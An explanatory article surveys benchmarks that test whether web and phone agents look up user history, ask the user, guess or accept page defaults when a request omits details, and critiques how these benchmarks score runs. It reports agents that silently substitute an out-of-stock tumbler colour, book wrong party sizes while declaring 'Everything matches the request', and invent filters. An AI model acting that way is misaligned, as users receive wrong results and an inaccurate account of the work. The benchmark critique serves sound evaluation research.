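# Clarify-to-personalise queries: when web agents should ask for user context instead of guessing

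## What are a web agent's choices when a request leaves something out?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by operating websites step by step. Users seldom spell out every detail of a task. To study how agents handle these gaps, researchers write clarify-to-personalise queries, which deliberately omit details so that an agent can complete them correctly only with information about the particular user. This user context includes the user's habits, location, preferences and plans for the occasion.

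The request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant's name, the time and the party size. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use this example in *iPrefBench*, a test of agents that operate a simulated phone. The agent can find the restaurant in the user's past bookings, so it doesn't need to ask. Only the user can supply the time and party size, because they are specific to tomorrow's dinner rather than a matter of habit. Ning and colleagues call the restaurant an inferable detail, and the time and party size ask-only details.

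### How a web agent works

Unlike a chatbot or search assistant, which mostly retrieves and summarises text, a web agent presses buttons and submits forms, so a wrong assumption can result in a real booking. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy risks in web agents, describes the cycle that all web agents share. The agent first captures the browser's current state as the page's source code, a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured outline of the page's links, buttons and fields) or a mixture of these. It passes this observation and the user's task to a large language model, which reasons about the page and picks the next action. The browser carries out the action, and the changed page becomes the next observation.

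*Go-Browse* (2025) trains web agents by having them explore websites. At each step, the model receives the goal, the accessibility tree, the permitted actions, its earlier actions and any error from the last one. It writes out its reasoning and then a single command, such as a click or some text to type. One permitted command sends a message to the user, but it also ends the run, so an agent that asks a question can't go on to finish the task.

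Other designs let the agent get an answer from the user during the task. OpenAI's *computer using Agent* describes a loop in which the model clicks, scrolls and types until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user's input. Ning and colleagues give their agents a separate action for asking the user, and the agents treat the reply as another observation and continue. These agents use phone apps instead of websites, but the loop and the booking forms are the same.

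### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when its words have more than one meaning, and underspecified when the meaning is clear but a value is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates underspecification with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and mentions plans to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has only one meaning, but the listener cannot tell which city the speaker is heading for. The word "bat" is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. As the entry notes, people use "ambiguous" for both cases in everyday speech. Much of the research on agents does the same.

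*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026), a project on long tasks with missing information, distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones by what happens when an agent tries to do the work. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, any of which might satisfy the user. An underspecified request lacks something without which the task will fail, or very probably fail. The restaurant request is underspecified by either account.

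The difference matters because an agent discovers the two problems in different ways. "Book a table at the Anchor" is ambiguous in a town with two restaurants of that name, and a search for the name will show the agent both. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" is clear but leaves out the party size. The agent discovers the omission only when it reaches a form with a field for party size, and it may not notice at all if "2 guests" is already selected.

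Not every missing detail needs to be filled in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an order for filet mignon, which doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. A diner would send back the raw filet that a butcher's customer would expect. Similarly, a web agent needs the party size to book a table, but not to look up when the restaurant opens.

### Look up, ask, guess, accept the default or stop

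An agent that lacks a detail can search the user's history, ask the user, guess, leave the page's default value in place, or stop. For the restaurant request, it should search the history to identify the restaurant and ask the user for the time and party size.

Looking up the missing detail in the user's history takes none of the user's attention, but the history may not contain the detail, or may contain an old habit. Ning and colleagues describe a user who tells the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". The log held many morning runs, but over the past month the user had switched to cycling. The agent started recording a run. It had the whole log from the start, so it misinterpreted the evidence rather than failing to find it.

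An agent can ask the user for information that no log contains. In another of the *iPrefBench* tasks, the user says that a friend paid for both their tickets to a show and tells the agent to send the friend the user's share. The agent asked which friend and how much, and the user gave a name and the amount, $85. Pu and colleagues list the drawbacks of asking as interruption of the work, delay, and the mental effort of switching attention. If the history already contains the answer, the user is interrupted needlessly, and an agent that keeps asking in such cases defeats the purpose of delegating the task.

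An agent may also notice that a detail is missing and make a silent guess. One *iPrefBench* user wanted a ride "with friends" but didn't say how many people were going. The agent assumed there were at most four and booked a car with one seat too few for the group of five. Guesses are sometimes right, and a guess may serve the user better than a question when a mistake is easy to undo. But the user can't tell that the agent guessed, and so has no reason to check.

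An agent that uses a silent default doesn't identify the missing detail as something to decide. Ning and colleagues report a run in which the user wanted dinner the next night at a nice Japanese restaurant. The agent chose an izakaya (a Japanese pub), left the app's party size at two, took the first free slot at 7:00 and noted on the review page: "Everything matches the request." The request had mentioned neither party size nor time, so the booking didn't contradict it, but the user wanted a table for three at 7:30. Looking up the user's history would not have fixed the booking either, because the recent restaurant entries that the paper prints from it are all for two people. The history did show that the user habitually chose bar seats at such places, which the agent also missed.

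A silent guess and a silent default can lead to the same wrong booking, but they need different fixes. An agent that guesses has detected that information is missing, so it needs better judgement about when to ask. An agent that accepts a default has not detected the gap, so a rule such as "ask when unsure" will not help until it learns to do so.

Stopping prevents a wrong booking, but the user still has no booking. It can be the right choice, for instance when the preferred option is unavailable and the user would accept no substitute, but more often it just abandons the task. When *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026), a test on live websites, withheld the user's history from two agent programs, AgentOccam filled the gaps with random or generic values and continued, while Browser-Use requested clarification and ended the run. Neither completed a single request successfully with any of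 the five language models tested. Yet AgentOccam scored roughly twice as high as Browser-Use for carrying out the task itself, so a test of completion alone would have favoured the agent that guessed.

### What "clarify" means in clarify-to-personalise

*Persona2Web* (Kim et al., February 2026) introduced the term "clarify-to-personalize" for the principle of hiding details of a request that the agent must recover from the user's history. The paper calls the resulting queries ambiguous, though most of the missing details are values rather than choices between meanings.

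The name "clarify-to-personalise" is misleading, because clarifying usually means asking somebody, and *Persona2Web* has no user to answer questions. One component of the agent, the planner, decides at a given step whether it needs the user's history and, if so, writes a search query. A second component retrieves matching entries, and a third infers the preference from them and passes it back to guide the next action. Ning and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks therefore lists *Persona2Web* as testing details an agent can infer but none that it can only get by asking. It could test an agent on the user's usual restaurant, for example, but not on the size of tomorrow's party.

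*PersonaTrail* (July 2026), a test for web agents, works the same way. Given "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy", the agent should consult a browsing history, in which each entry records a time, a web address, a page element and what the user did with it. Other requests refer to a single past event, such as viewing a recipe last Tuesday. In both cases, the agent is meant to consult the history without a conversation with the user.

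The term "clarification" therefore covers both looking up a detail in the user's stored history and asking the user for it. Skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. An agent might search a year of browsing records flawlessly and still not realise that a detail is missing from them, and a test with no user to ask would not reveal this failure.

Kim and colleagues use "situational awareness" to mean an agent's ability to notice, at a given step of a task, that it needs user context and to identify which context it needs. AI-safety researchers use the same phrase for a different idea, a model's knowledge that it is an AI or that it is being tested.

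### Older work on when to ask

Software designers faced the choice between acting and asking well before language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out twelve principles for programs in which the user and an automated service share the initiative. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook that analysed the user's open email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it waited, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

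Horvitz justified this behaviour by comparing the value of each outcome. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but when the user does want the action, asking first is usually somewhat worse than just acting. The system should therefore wait when the user is unlikely to want the action, ask when the probability is in a middle range, and act when it is higher. Under his fifth principle, a system that is unsure of the user's intentions should open a dialogue, but should take into account the harm of bothering the user needlessly. If the user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a while, apologised and disappeared.

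Another of the principles recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is uncertain. When LookOut could not identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. For the restaurant request, a web agent could similarly open the usual restaurant's booking page and let the user enter the time and party size. Stopping there would still give the user the benefit of the work already done. The comparison is limited, however, because LookOut was mostly unsure whether the user wanted its help at all, whereas a web agent has received an explicit request and lacks only some of the details.

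The philosophy of language offers a standard for how much to ask. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treats talk as a joint effort in which each contribution should suit the purpose of the exchange at that stage. Under his two maxims of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. He compares this to helping someone mend a car, where a person who needs four screws expects to be handed four, "rather than two or six". Ning and colleagues apply the idea to agents, which they think should ask for every ask-only detail and nothing else.

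The maxims also explain why users leave things out. "My usual restaurant" is informative enough for a helper who knows the user's habits, so giving the name would be superfluous. But the request is not informative enough without the party size, which no helper could know, so the agent has to ask. Grice was unsure about the second maxim because too much information might merely waste time. That doubt matters less for an agent's questions, since users usually delegate tasks to save time.

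Later research on search and question answering made clarifying questions measurable. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) divide the problem into deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and using the answer. They warn against asking about unlikely meanings. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does, so a system should not ask. In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) assembled about 12,000 test items and separated words with several meanings from well-formed requests that lack a who, when, where or what. The phrase "source of Nile" is ambiguous because it could mean the river's origin or a board game, while a request for gift ideas for one's mother is well formed but omits what she likes.

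Neither of these studies gives the model a record of the user, so it can only ask about the mother's tastes or guess them. A web agent with access to past purchases might find them there. It has to decide whether to seek the missing detail and where to get it, possibly halfway through a purchase.

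## How is a query written so that it cannot be completed without user context?

To write an incomplete request for a test, researchers start from a complete one. They need the right answer to score the agent, and they need to know where the agent could have found it. So they invent a user with particular habits, write a request that spells out what this user wants, and then remove parts of it.

### Inventing a user and a year of browsing

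Kim and colleagues began with 50 fictional people. They spread occupation, age, gender and marital status evenly across the group and filtered out implausible combinations, such as a 16-year-old professor. The language model GPT-4o then chose which of 21 areas of online life, including groceries, car rental and health, would matter to each person, and wrote preferences for each chosen area. For restaurants, the researchers prompted it for four or five preferences, such as favourite cuisines and a price limit, and two or three habits, such as using OpenTable for weekday business dinners.

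In the main test, the agent is not given this profile and can only search a browsing history, which GPT-4o generated in three steps. The model first wrote a calendar of events that fit the person's routines, some frequent (commuting, shopping) and some rare (travel, medical check-ups). The researchers had about a tenth of the record cancelled or changed to make it untidy, like real life.

The model then broke each event into actions of five kinds: web searches, site visits, purchases, bookings and reviews. A quick errand became one or two actions, while a holiday might become eight, from searching for a destination to reviewing the hotel.

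Finally, the model turned each action into a history entry with a time, a type, a website and a description, using the profile again to add brands, sizes and other specifics. For example, one user's history includes a hardcover business book bought in February 2024. The entry doesn't mention a preference for hardcovers, so the agent has to notice that every book purchase on record is a hardcover.

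Each person's history has about 2,000 entries covering a year. Kim and colleagues wanted related actions to lie far apart, so that an agent would have to connect distant entries to see a habit. Their published prompt places an event's actions around its date, so much of the scatter must come from recurring events. Preferences seem harder to find this way. When the researchers gave two models the profile instead of the history, every score went up.

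### Masking the request

After defining the user, Kim and colleagues wrote each request in full and then removed information in two stages. The full version, Level 0, might be: "At zocdoc.com, search for doctors near Southside Jacksonville who is a female." Level 1 masks the website, so the request ends with "at my preferred website". Level 2 also masks the preferences, so the user asks for doctors "in my usual area" who "match my preferred provider gender", still on the preferred website.

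A Level 2 request usually leaves out the website and two preferences. On sites where location matters, such as Amazon or the restaurant-booking service Resy, the agent must also find out where the user lives, even if the request doesn't mention location. The researchers took 144 real websites from earlier benchmarks and kept the 105 that were still accessible and had no regional restrictions or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors).

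Failures are easier to interpret because the underlying task is the same at all three levels. An agent that fails at Level 0 has trouble with the website or with following instructions. An agent that succeeds at Level 0 but fails at Level 2 has trouble handling the missing information.

### Adding details that no history contains

All the masked values in *Persona2Web* are supposed to be somewhere in the user's history. A benchmark that Ning and colleagues published in October 2026 also omits details that are not in the history, and it labels every omitted detail as either inferable or ask-only. It has 130 phone tasks for one fictional user, Jordan Avery, whose activity log has 3,051 events across 26 apps.

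Coding agents drafted 188 candidate tasks, and eight people checked each omitted detail. For an inferable detail, the log had to contain an explicit fact or a dominant pattern. If the evidence was weak or mixed, the reviewers edited the app data until it supported a clear preference. For an ask-only detail, they made sure the log did not reveal the answer. Two more people then carried out the tasks on the simulated phone to confirm they were possible.

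The average task has about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only ones. Fifty-four of the 130 tasks have no ask-only detail, so an agent that always questions the user will often do so needlessly. In 35 tasks, the evidence is in a different app from the one where the agent needs it. For example, the task might be to book a table when the user's dining preference appears only in their restaurant ratings.

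Some tasks also prevent the agent from just copying the most common value in the log. In 11 of them, the instruction contradicts the user's habit, as when someone who normally takes cheap rides wants a premium car for a special trip. In 10, the habit has changed, as when someone who used to book window seats has recently been choosing aisle seats.

In another 13 tasks, the preferred option is unavailable. One user says, "My tumbler's seen better days — reorder me my insulated tumbler." The agent can infer the model and colour, cream, from the log, but cream is out of stock. The user would accept black, but the agent can learn that only by asking. In the published example, the agent ordered the tumbler in rose and didn't mention the change.

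### Does the missing detail matter?

An agent may still be able to act on a request after words are removed from it, either because it can work out the missing part or because the shorter request is a different task that is perfectly clear. Pu and colleagues tell these cases apart by having agents attempt the shortened tasks. Their tasks come from three existing benchmarks and cover office work, code repair and tool use, so the missing details concern the job rather than a user's habits, but the same check would work for personal details.

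They first selected tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions. A language model then marked pieces of information that it could remove, and sorted them into four types:

- **Goal:** what the agent should produce, such as the name and format of a report.
- **Constraint:** the rules and limits, such as a budget for a flight.
- **Input:** where the data comes from, such as a particular file.
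- **Context:** background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to.

The model scored each piece of information as 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task fails without it) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover it). It then ranked the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can find it only in the instruction. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could list the folder's contents.

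The model then deleted the piece or replaced it with something vaguer. One spreadsheet task requires header cells in a particular sky blue. The version with that detail deleted includes the instruction to change the colour but not which colour to use, while the two reworded versions use "a specific shade of blue" and "an appropriate color".

A language model can wrongly predict what matters, as one published example suggests. The original task tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version omits the calculation but still requires a payroll file with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The agent is supposed to ask what to calculate, but it can mostly infer that from the "Total Earnings" heading.

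Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each shortened task several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if no run succeeds, divergent if only some succeed, and benign if all succeed. If every run fails in the same way, a language model judges whether the request has turned into a new task. For instance, removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users.

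Deletion from the office tasks produced 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. More than a third of the deletions did not reliably cause failure, even though the selection had favoured important pieces. The final set of 285 tasks deliberately includes 70 benign ones because the agent does not need to ask a question in them.

The labels predict how well an agent does without the deleted text. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 50 outcome-critical tool-use tasks when it had full instructions. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. After the deletion, it solved 14% of them without asking and 70% when it could question a simulated user who knew the deleted text. It solved 90% of the benign tasks without asking. But whether a gap is critical may depend on the agent. GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical code-repair tasks without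 asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

Access to the simulated user restored only part of the lost performance. Averaged over the models, all from late 2025, success on the tool-use tasks fell from 96% to 44% and recovered to 73%. On the office tasks, it fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37%. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both regained 32 percentage points on the tool-use tasks, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question.

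The description of the user changed how often an agent asked questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. With the executive, it recovered less of the lost work overall (17 points instead of 26), but more per question.

These trials show whether a gap stops the tested agents from completing the task. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculate whether a missing fact can matter to any agent. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. An operator knows facts that the records lack, and a solver finds the best plan with and without each fact.

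They give every plan a loss. It is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact must choose a plan that might face either situation. The value of asking is the loss of the safest plan, the one with the least bad worst case:

$$\Delta = \min_{\text{plans}}\ \max\{\text{loss without the fact},\ \text{loss with the fact}\}$$

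If the same plan is best either way, Δ is zero and the question can't improve the decision. In a task with two vehicles, the records say that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it must return by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, Δ is 0.353. Vehicle 2 must also return earlier than recorded today, by 10:40, but this doesn't change the best plan.

Tang and colleagues plant such decoys in their tasks, which contain 131 facts that matter and 95 decoys of the same form. An agent that asks about everything learns both kinds at the same rate, whereas one that thinks about its plan should mostly learn the facts that matter. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, since otherwise an agent could learn everything at once by asking "any other constraints?"

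A fact can change the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing the price. The price of maltose, by contrast, does change the recipe. The value of a question can also depend on what else the agent knows. A 25-minute limit on rides has a Δ of zero for an agent with only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other facts.

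Neither *Persona2Web* nor *iPrefBench* has matched decoys of this kind, though they would be easy to add. For the restaurant booking, a decoy could be the user's favourite dish, which is personal and related to dinner but isn't needed for any field on the booking form.

### Is there one right answer, and is it where it should be?

A missing detail makes a fair test only if it has one correct value and the agent can get that value from the intended source and nowhere else. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took particular care over this when writing the 210 search tasks in *INTERACTCOMP*. They paired an obscure answer with a similar but famous one, and described only what the two have in common.

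One task describes a sport in which two sides take turns, players hit a very fast projectile, and the other team tries to intercept it in the air. The answer is hornussen, though most people would say baseball. In hornussen, a Swiss sport, players launch a puck with a long, whip-like rod and defenders stop it with wooden boards. A simulated user knows about the puck and the boards, and answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

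Other annotators discarded a task if the description and the hidden details together allowed a second answer. To check that the agent needed the user, they read the first five pages of Google results and had three models attempt the task with a search engine but no user to ask. They sent the task back for revision if two of the models succeeded. In later tests, eight models scored between 7% and 10% with search alone, and between 41% and 72% when they received the hidden details.

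In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) write queries that require user input partway through a search. They start with questions that take several searches to answer, each building on the last. They then make the description at one, two or three steps vague enough to fit several candidates, or introduce a factual error. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, contains 211 tasks, mainly in Chinese, with 463 of these altered points in total.

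Tao and colleagues choose a step only if its target has close lookalikes, if the search can continue after a wrong choice, and if a single clue from the user is enough to identify the target. The second condition matters because a dead end would alert the agent to its mistake.

It is harder to guarantee a single right answer for a person's habits than for the name of a sport. In one *Persona2Web* query, the user wants monitors that meet their "preferred condition and review threshold". The agent retrieved history entries in which the user shopped for monitors on both eBay and Best Buy, with no clear favourite, and it picked Best Buy. It found no minimum rating, so it filtered for four stars and above.

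Kim and colleagues count the filter as an invented preference. That is fair, but either the look-up missed a minimum rating in the history, or the agent could only have learned the rating by asking, in a test with nobody to ask. The researchers describe checking that their profiles are plausible, but not that an agent can recover every masked value from the finished history. Ning and colleagues avoid this problem by editing the data until the evidence is clear, though the resulting log is probably tidier than any real person's.

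### How often would a guess succeed?

If a town has 20 restaurants, each with 10 possible times and 6 party sizes, an agent can make 20 × 10 × 6 = 1,200 different bookings. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 1,200 chance of being right. The odds improve quickly once it has some of the details, from the history or by luck.

| Details the agent already has right | Bookings left to choose from | Chance of the right booking |
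|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.08% |
| Party size, because the form's default is correct | 200 | 0.5% |
| Restaurant, from the history | 60 | 1.7% |
| Restaurant and party size | 10 | 10% |
| Restaurant, party size and time | 1 | 100% |

A correct default for the party size multiplies the agent's chance of success by six. If the first free time also suits the user, an agent that looked up the restaurant makes a perfect booking without noticing that any information was missing. Repeated attempts raise the chance further. Pu and colleagues require only one success in three tries, which an agent with a 10% chance on each try achieves 27% of the time.

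A sensible guesser will also do better than blind choice, because some values are more common than others. Suppose that half of all bookings are for two people and a quarter are for 7:30. If party size and time are independent, an agent that knows the restaurant and picks these values will be right one time in eight.

Ning and colleagues therefore choose ask-only values that differ from the app's default whenever they can. Some guesses still seem to succeed. Kimi K3, one of the seven models they tested, got 39% of the ask-only details right but asked for only 16% of them. All seven models got a larger share right than they asked for, but the difference isn't an exact count of lucky guesses because the two figures average over tasks in different ways.

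A test in which the default is nearly always wrong exaggerates the danger of accepting one, since app designers presumably choose defaults that suit many users. An agent trained on such tasks might learn to ask about every pre-filled field. Including some tasks with a correct default would prevent this, as long as the scoring also records whether the agent obtained the detail or just left the field alone.

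Some masked values in *Persona2Web* are easier to guess than others. An agent can guess a user's preferred gender of doctor correctly about half the time, while "my usual area" is almost impossible to guess. Kim and colleagues cite the 0% success rate without the user's history as confirmation that agents need it. But half of the personalisation points in their published rubric are for retrieving the right history entries, and success requires full marks. If they applied the rubric unchanged, an agent without the history would have scored 0% even if it had guessed every value correctly.

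Without the history, partial scores for personalisation ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 out of 1. All five models scored higher with AgentOccam, which filled gaps with guesses, than with Browser-Use, which stopped. Probably only a few of the guesses were right.

### Do people talk like this?

Hardly anyone would ask for a doctor of "my preferred provider gender at my preferred website". This wording lists what is missing, so an agent can turn each phrase into a look-up without noticing a gap for itself. In one published log, the agent was given "Find books in my usual work category in my preferred format" and looked up the user's usual work-related book category, then the preferred format for books.

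The agent still has to find the answers and apply them on the website, which is hard, so Level 2 requests are a reasonable test of whether it can use a user's history. They are a weaker test of situational awareness, which Kim and colleagues also want to measure. The main exception is the user's location on sites that depend on it, since the agent may not be able to tell from the request that it needs the location. Some of their other requests sound more natural, such as one for the standings of "my NFL team and my MLB team".

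The requests in *iPrefBench* are closer to ordinary speech. Many still signal an inferable detail with a word like "usual" or "weekly". The details that an agent can only learn by asking mostly have no such signal. For example, a user who wants dinner tomorrow doesn't mention a "preferred party size". Another user wants a round trip for "a few days coming up", and in the published example the agent kept the departure and return dates the app had filled in.

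Coding agents, not real users, drafted the requests, and the reviewers judged whether they sounded natural. Nobody has shown that the requests leave out the same information that people leave out when they delegate a task.

The closest evidence on wording comes from Pu and colleagues, who hid information in the same office tasks in different ways. Agents solved 30% of the tasks when a detail was deleted, but only 19% when a vague phrase replaced it. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages agents to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas a deletion may let them see that something is missing. Some deletions are easy to notice. For example, removing "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells".

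However, these trials recorded only whether the agents succeeded, not whether they noticed that information was missing. A more direct experiment would give an agent the same booking task in two wordings, "a table at my usual restaurant for my usual number of people" and "a table at my usual restaurant", with the same hidden party size. The difference in how often the agent tried to find out the party size would show how much of its apparent awareness of the missing information came from the wording.

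## How does a test show whether the agent sought user context at the right step?

Researchers need a record of every time the agent sought user context and what it did with the answer, because a completed booking doesn't show when the agent noticed that a detail was missing, or whether it noticed at all. The two agent programs in *Persona2Web*, AgentOccam and Browser-Use, originally had no user history to search, so Kim and colleagues added a planner, a retriever and a generator to each.

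### How the agent consults the history

At each step, the planner either plans the next action on the page or writes a query to search the history, such as "user's preferred website for finding professional development courses".

The retriever then searches the history for entries similar in meaning to the query. It converts the query and each entry's type and description into lists of numbers, scores how closely they match, and returns up to 20 entries that score above 0.5 (a perfect match scores 1). When Kim and colleagues also included each entry's time and website, the preference score of an agent running on the model Qwen3-80B fell from 0.68 to 0.48 out of 1. They concluded that the extra text had obscured the descriptions.

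From the retrieved entries, the generator infers a preference and explains its reasoning in writing.

Each look-up therefore records what the agent searched for, which entries it received and what it concluded. This record helps locate failures. When one user asked for the standings of "my NFL team and my MLB team", the agent looked up both. It found the Baltimore Ravens but not the Baltimore Orioles, because several history entries mention the Orioles without calling them the user's favourite. The planner had correctly identified the baseball team as something to look up, so the fault lay in the search.

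### Looking things up during the task

With on-demand access, the agent can consult the history at any step. In the published example, the user's request is "Find sales negotiation courses that match my typical budget and course length limits."

The agent first looks up where the user finds professional courses. The history shows at least nine uses of Coursera, so the agent goes there and searches for "sales negotiation". At step 5, with the results on the screen, it checks the history again and learns that the user has looked for courses under $30 and under ten hours long. It opens the duration filter at step 6 and finishes at step 14.

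The agent made both look-ups in time to use them, but its answer was still poor. It recommended a course on making a sales pitch presentation, noting that the course mentions price negotiation, and two courses on the design program Canva. A test therefore has to score the look-ups separately from the answer.

### Looking everything up first

With pre-execution access, the agent must make all its look-ups in the user's history before its first action on the web. The published example uses a different task, a request for books in the user's "usual work category" and "preferred format". The agent made three look-ups and found that the user buys books on Amazon, is interested in product management and prefers hardcovers. It rewrote the request as instructions to go to Amazon, search for product management books and filter for hardcover editions, and then carried them out.

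The category look-up nearly failed. The retriever returned only two entries, and the agent had to infer the category from searches for online courses. The user's purchases of several books on product management were better evidence, but the agent saw them only when it looked up the preferred website and format. If it had missed the category, it would have had no chance to correct the mistake. As Kim and colleagues point out, a detail that the agent omits or gets wrong at this stage affects the whole run.

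The course task could work the same way. The agent would look up the website, budget and course length at the start, then write instructions to search Coursera for sales negotiation courses under $30 and ten hours. It could foresee all three needs because the request mentions the budget and length, and any online task needs a website. It would have trouble only with a need that first appeared on the page, such as a choice between beginner and advanced courses.

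Kim and colleagues intend the two schemes to test different abilities. On-demand access tests situational awareness, or noticing each need for user context as it arises. Pre-execution access tests whether the agent can plan far enough ahead to foresee every need.

### What on-demand access measures

Kim and colleagues justify on-demand access by arguing that agents "cannot assume users are available to answer queries at every step". This is realistic, since people often delegate a task to do something else. But the user's absence is only a reason to look details up instead of asking for them. It does not favour later look-ups over earlier ones, because both rely on the history alone. If anything, the user is most likely to be available at the start, having just typed the request.

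They also write that on-demand access tests "timely personalization intervention under realistic constraints", and that a good agent consults the history exactly when the current step requires it. But few of their tasks have a step that does. The agent that searched for courses could have looked up the budget at step 1 as easily as at step 5, because the request already mentioned it. An agent with on-demand access could make every look-up at the start, as if it had pre-execution access.

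Testing whether an agent notices during a task that it needs more information requires gaps that it can't see at the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks of this kind, each with three to five pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing it can consult defines how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated person who knows the answers.

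Trinh and colleagues checked that the gaps were hidden by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions without access to the databases. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which the agent can often see in the description.

Pre-execution access imposes a similar restriction, because the agent has to identify what user context it needs before it sees any page. Yet agents recovered the user's preferred website and other preferences about equally well with either kind of access. The personalisation score, averaged over the ten combinations of agent program and model that Kim and colleagues tested, was 0.62 with on-demand access and 0.64 with pre-execution access. This suggests that the request alone is enough for agents to identify most of the user context they need.

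The comparison is indirect, since one benchmark tests look-ups and the other tests questions. Pre-execution access also gives the agent a rewritten request, which might make up for any needs it failed to foresee. Conclusions about individual models have the same problem. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 is better suited to situational awareness because it scored slightly higher with on-demand access. But on-demand access also lets an agent retry a failed search later in the task, so better timing may not explain the higher score.

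### How *Persona2Web* scores a run

An LLM judge, a language model that scores an agent's record against a rubric, reads the whole run, including the agent's written reasoning. Kim and colleagues use GPT-5-mini for this. It awards points as follows:

| Score | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 5 for finding the right website in the history, 5 for going to it | 10 |
| Preferences | For each of two preferences, 2.5 for retrieving it and 2.5 for applying it | 10 |
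| Location, on sites that depend on it | 2.5 for retrieving it, 2.5 for applying it (added to the preference score) | 5 |
| Intent satisfaction | 10 for completing the task, 5 if something outside the agent's control blocked the decisive action | 10 |

The preference score is points earned divided by points available, which total 10 on most sites and 15 on sites that depend on location. A run counts as a success only if the agent gets full marks for the website, preferences and intent satisfaction.

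Suppose a user asks for a hotel room in Chicago next Friday, on their preferred website, with their usual room type and cancellation terms. The agent finds the right website in the history and goes there. It also retrieves both preferences, a king-size bed and free cancellation. It filters for the bed but forgets about cancellation and books a non-refundable room. If location is not scored separately here, the preference score is:

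$$\frac{\overbrace{2.5 + 2.5}^{\text{bed: retrieved, applied}} + \overbrace{2.5 + 0}^{\text{cancellation: retrieved, not applied}}}{10} = 0.75$$

The agent gets 10 out of 10 for the website and, because it completed a booking, 10 out of 10 for intent satisfaction, but it still fails the task. Failing is the right result for a user who may need to cancel, and the separate scores show that the agent found the preference but did not apply it correctly.

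The boundary between the scores isn't always clear. Kim and colleagues define intent satisfaction as completing the task regardless of personalisation, but their rubric gives no points if the agent selects the "wrong item". A judge could decide that a non-refundable room is the wrong item and penalise the same mistake under both scores.

None of the points depend directly on when the agent looked something up. For a website, for example, the judge checks whether the right one appears in "ANY of the memory responses". If the hotel agent always handles the bed correctly, a literal reading of the rubric gives these scores for different ways of handling the cancellation terms:

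| What the agent does about the cancellation terms | Points for retrieving | Points for applying | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks them up before opening the website and applies them | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Looks them up on the results page and applies them | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Looks them up on the results page and forgets them | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Looks them up only after booking the wrong room | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
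| Never looks them up but guesses correctly | 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Never looks them up and books the wrong room | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

An agent that forgets a preference, one that looks it up too late and one that guesses correctly all score 0.75. Lateness lowers the score only if it prevents the agent from applying the detail. This is partly reasonable for look-ups, because searching the history doesn't interrupt the user. It makes little difference whether the agent learns the cancellation terms at step 1 or step 5, as long as it knows them before it books.

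The rubric also has no penalty for unnecessary look-ups, although Kim and colleagues classify them as an error, "redundant history access". In one such case, a user wanted to compare shore excursions for a cruise, and the agent consulted the history six times in nine steps, including two nearly identical queries about the cruise itinerary. An agent that consulted the history at every step could get full marks without judging whether it needed to.

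The retrieval points don't isolate situational awareness either, because they depend on both the planner and the retriever. In the baseball example, the agent recognised that it needed to know the user's team and searched for it, but the search failed. It would get no retrieval points for that preference, the same as an agent that never searched. The judge could distinguish these two agents by awarding points for the query itself, which is in the record.

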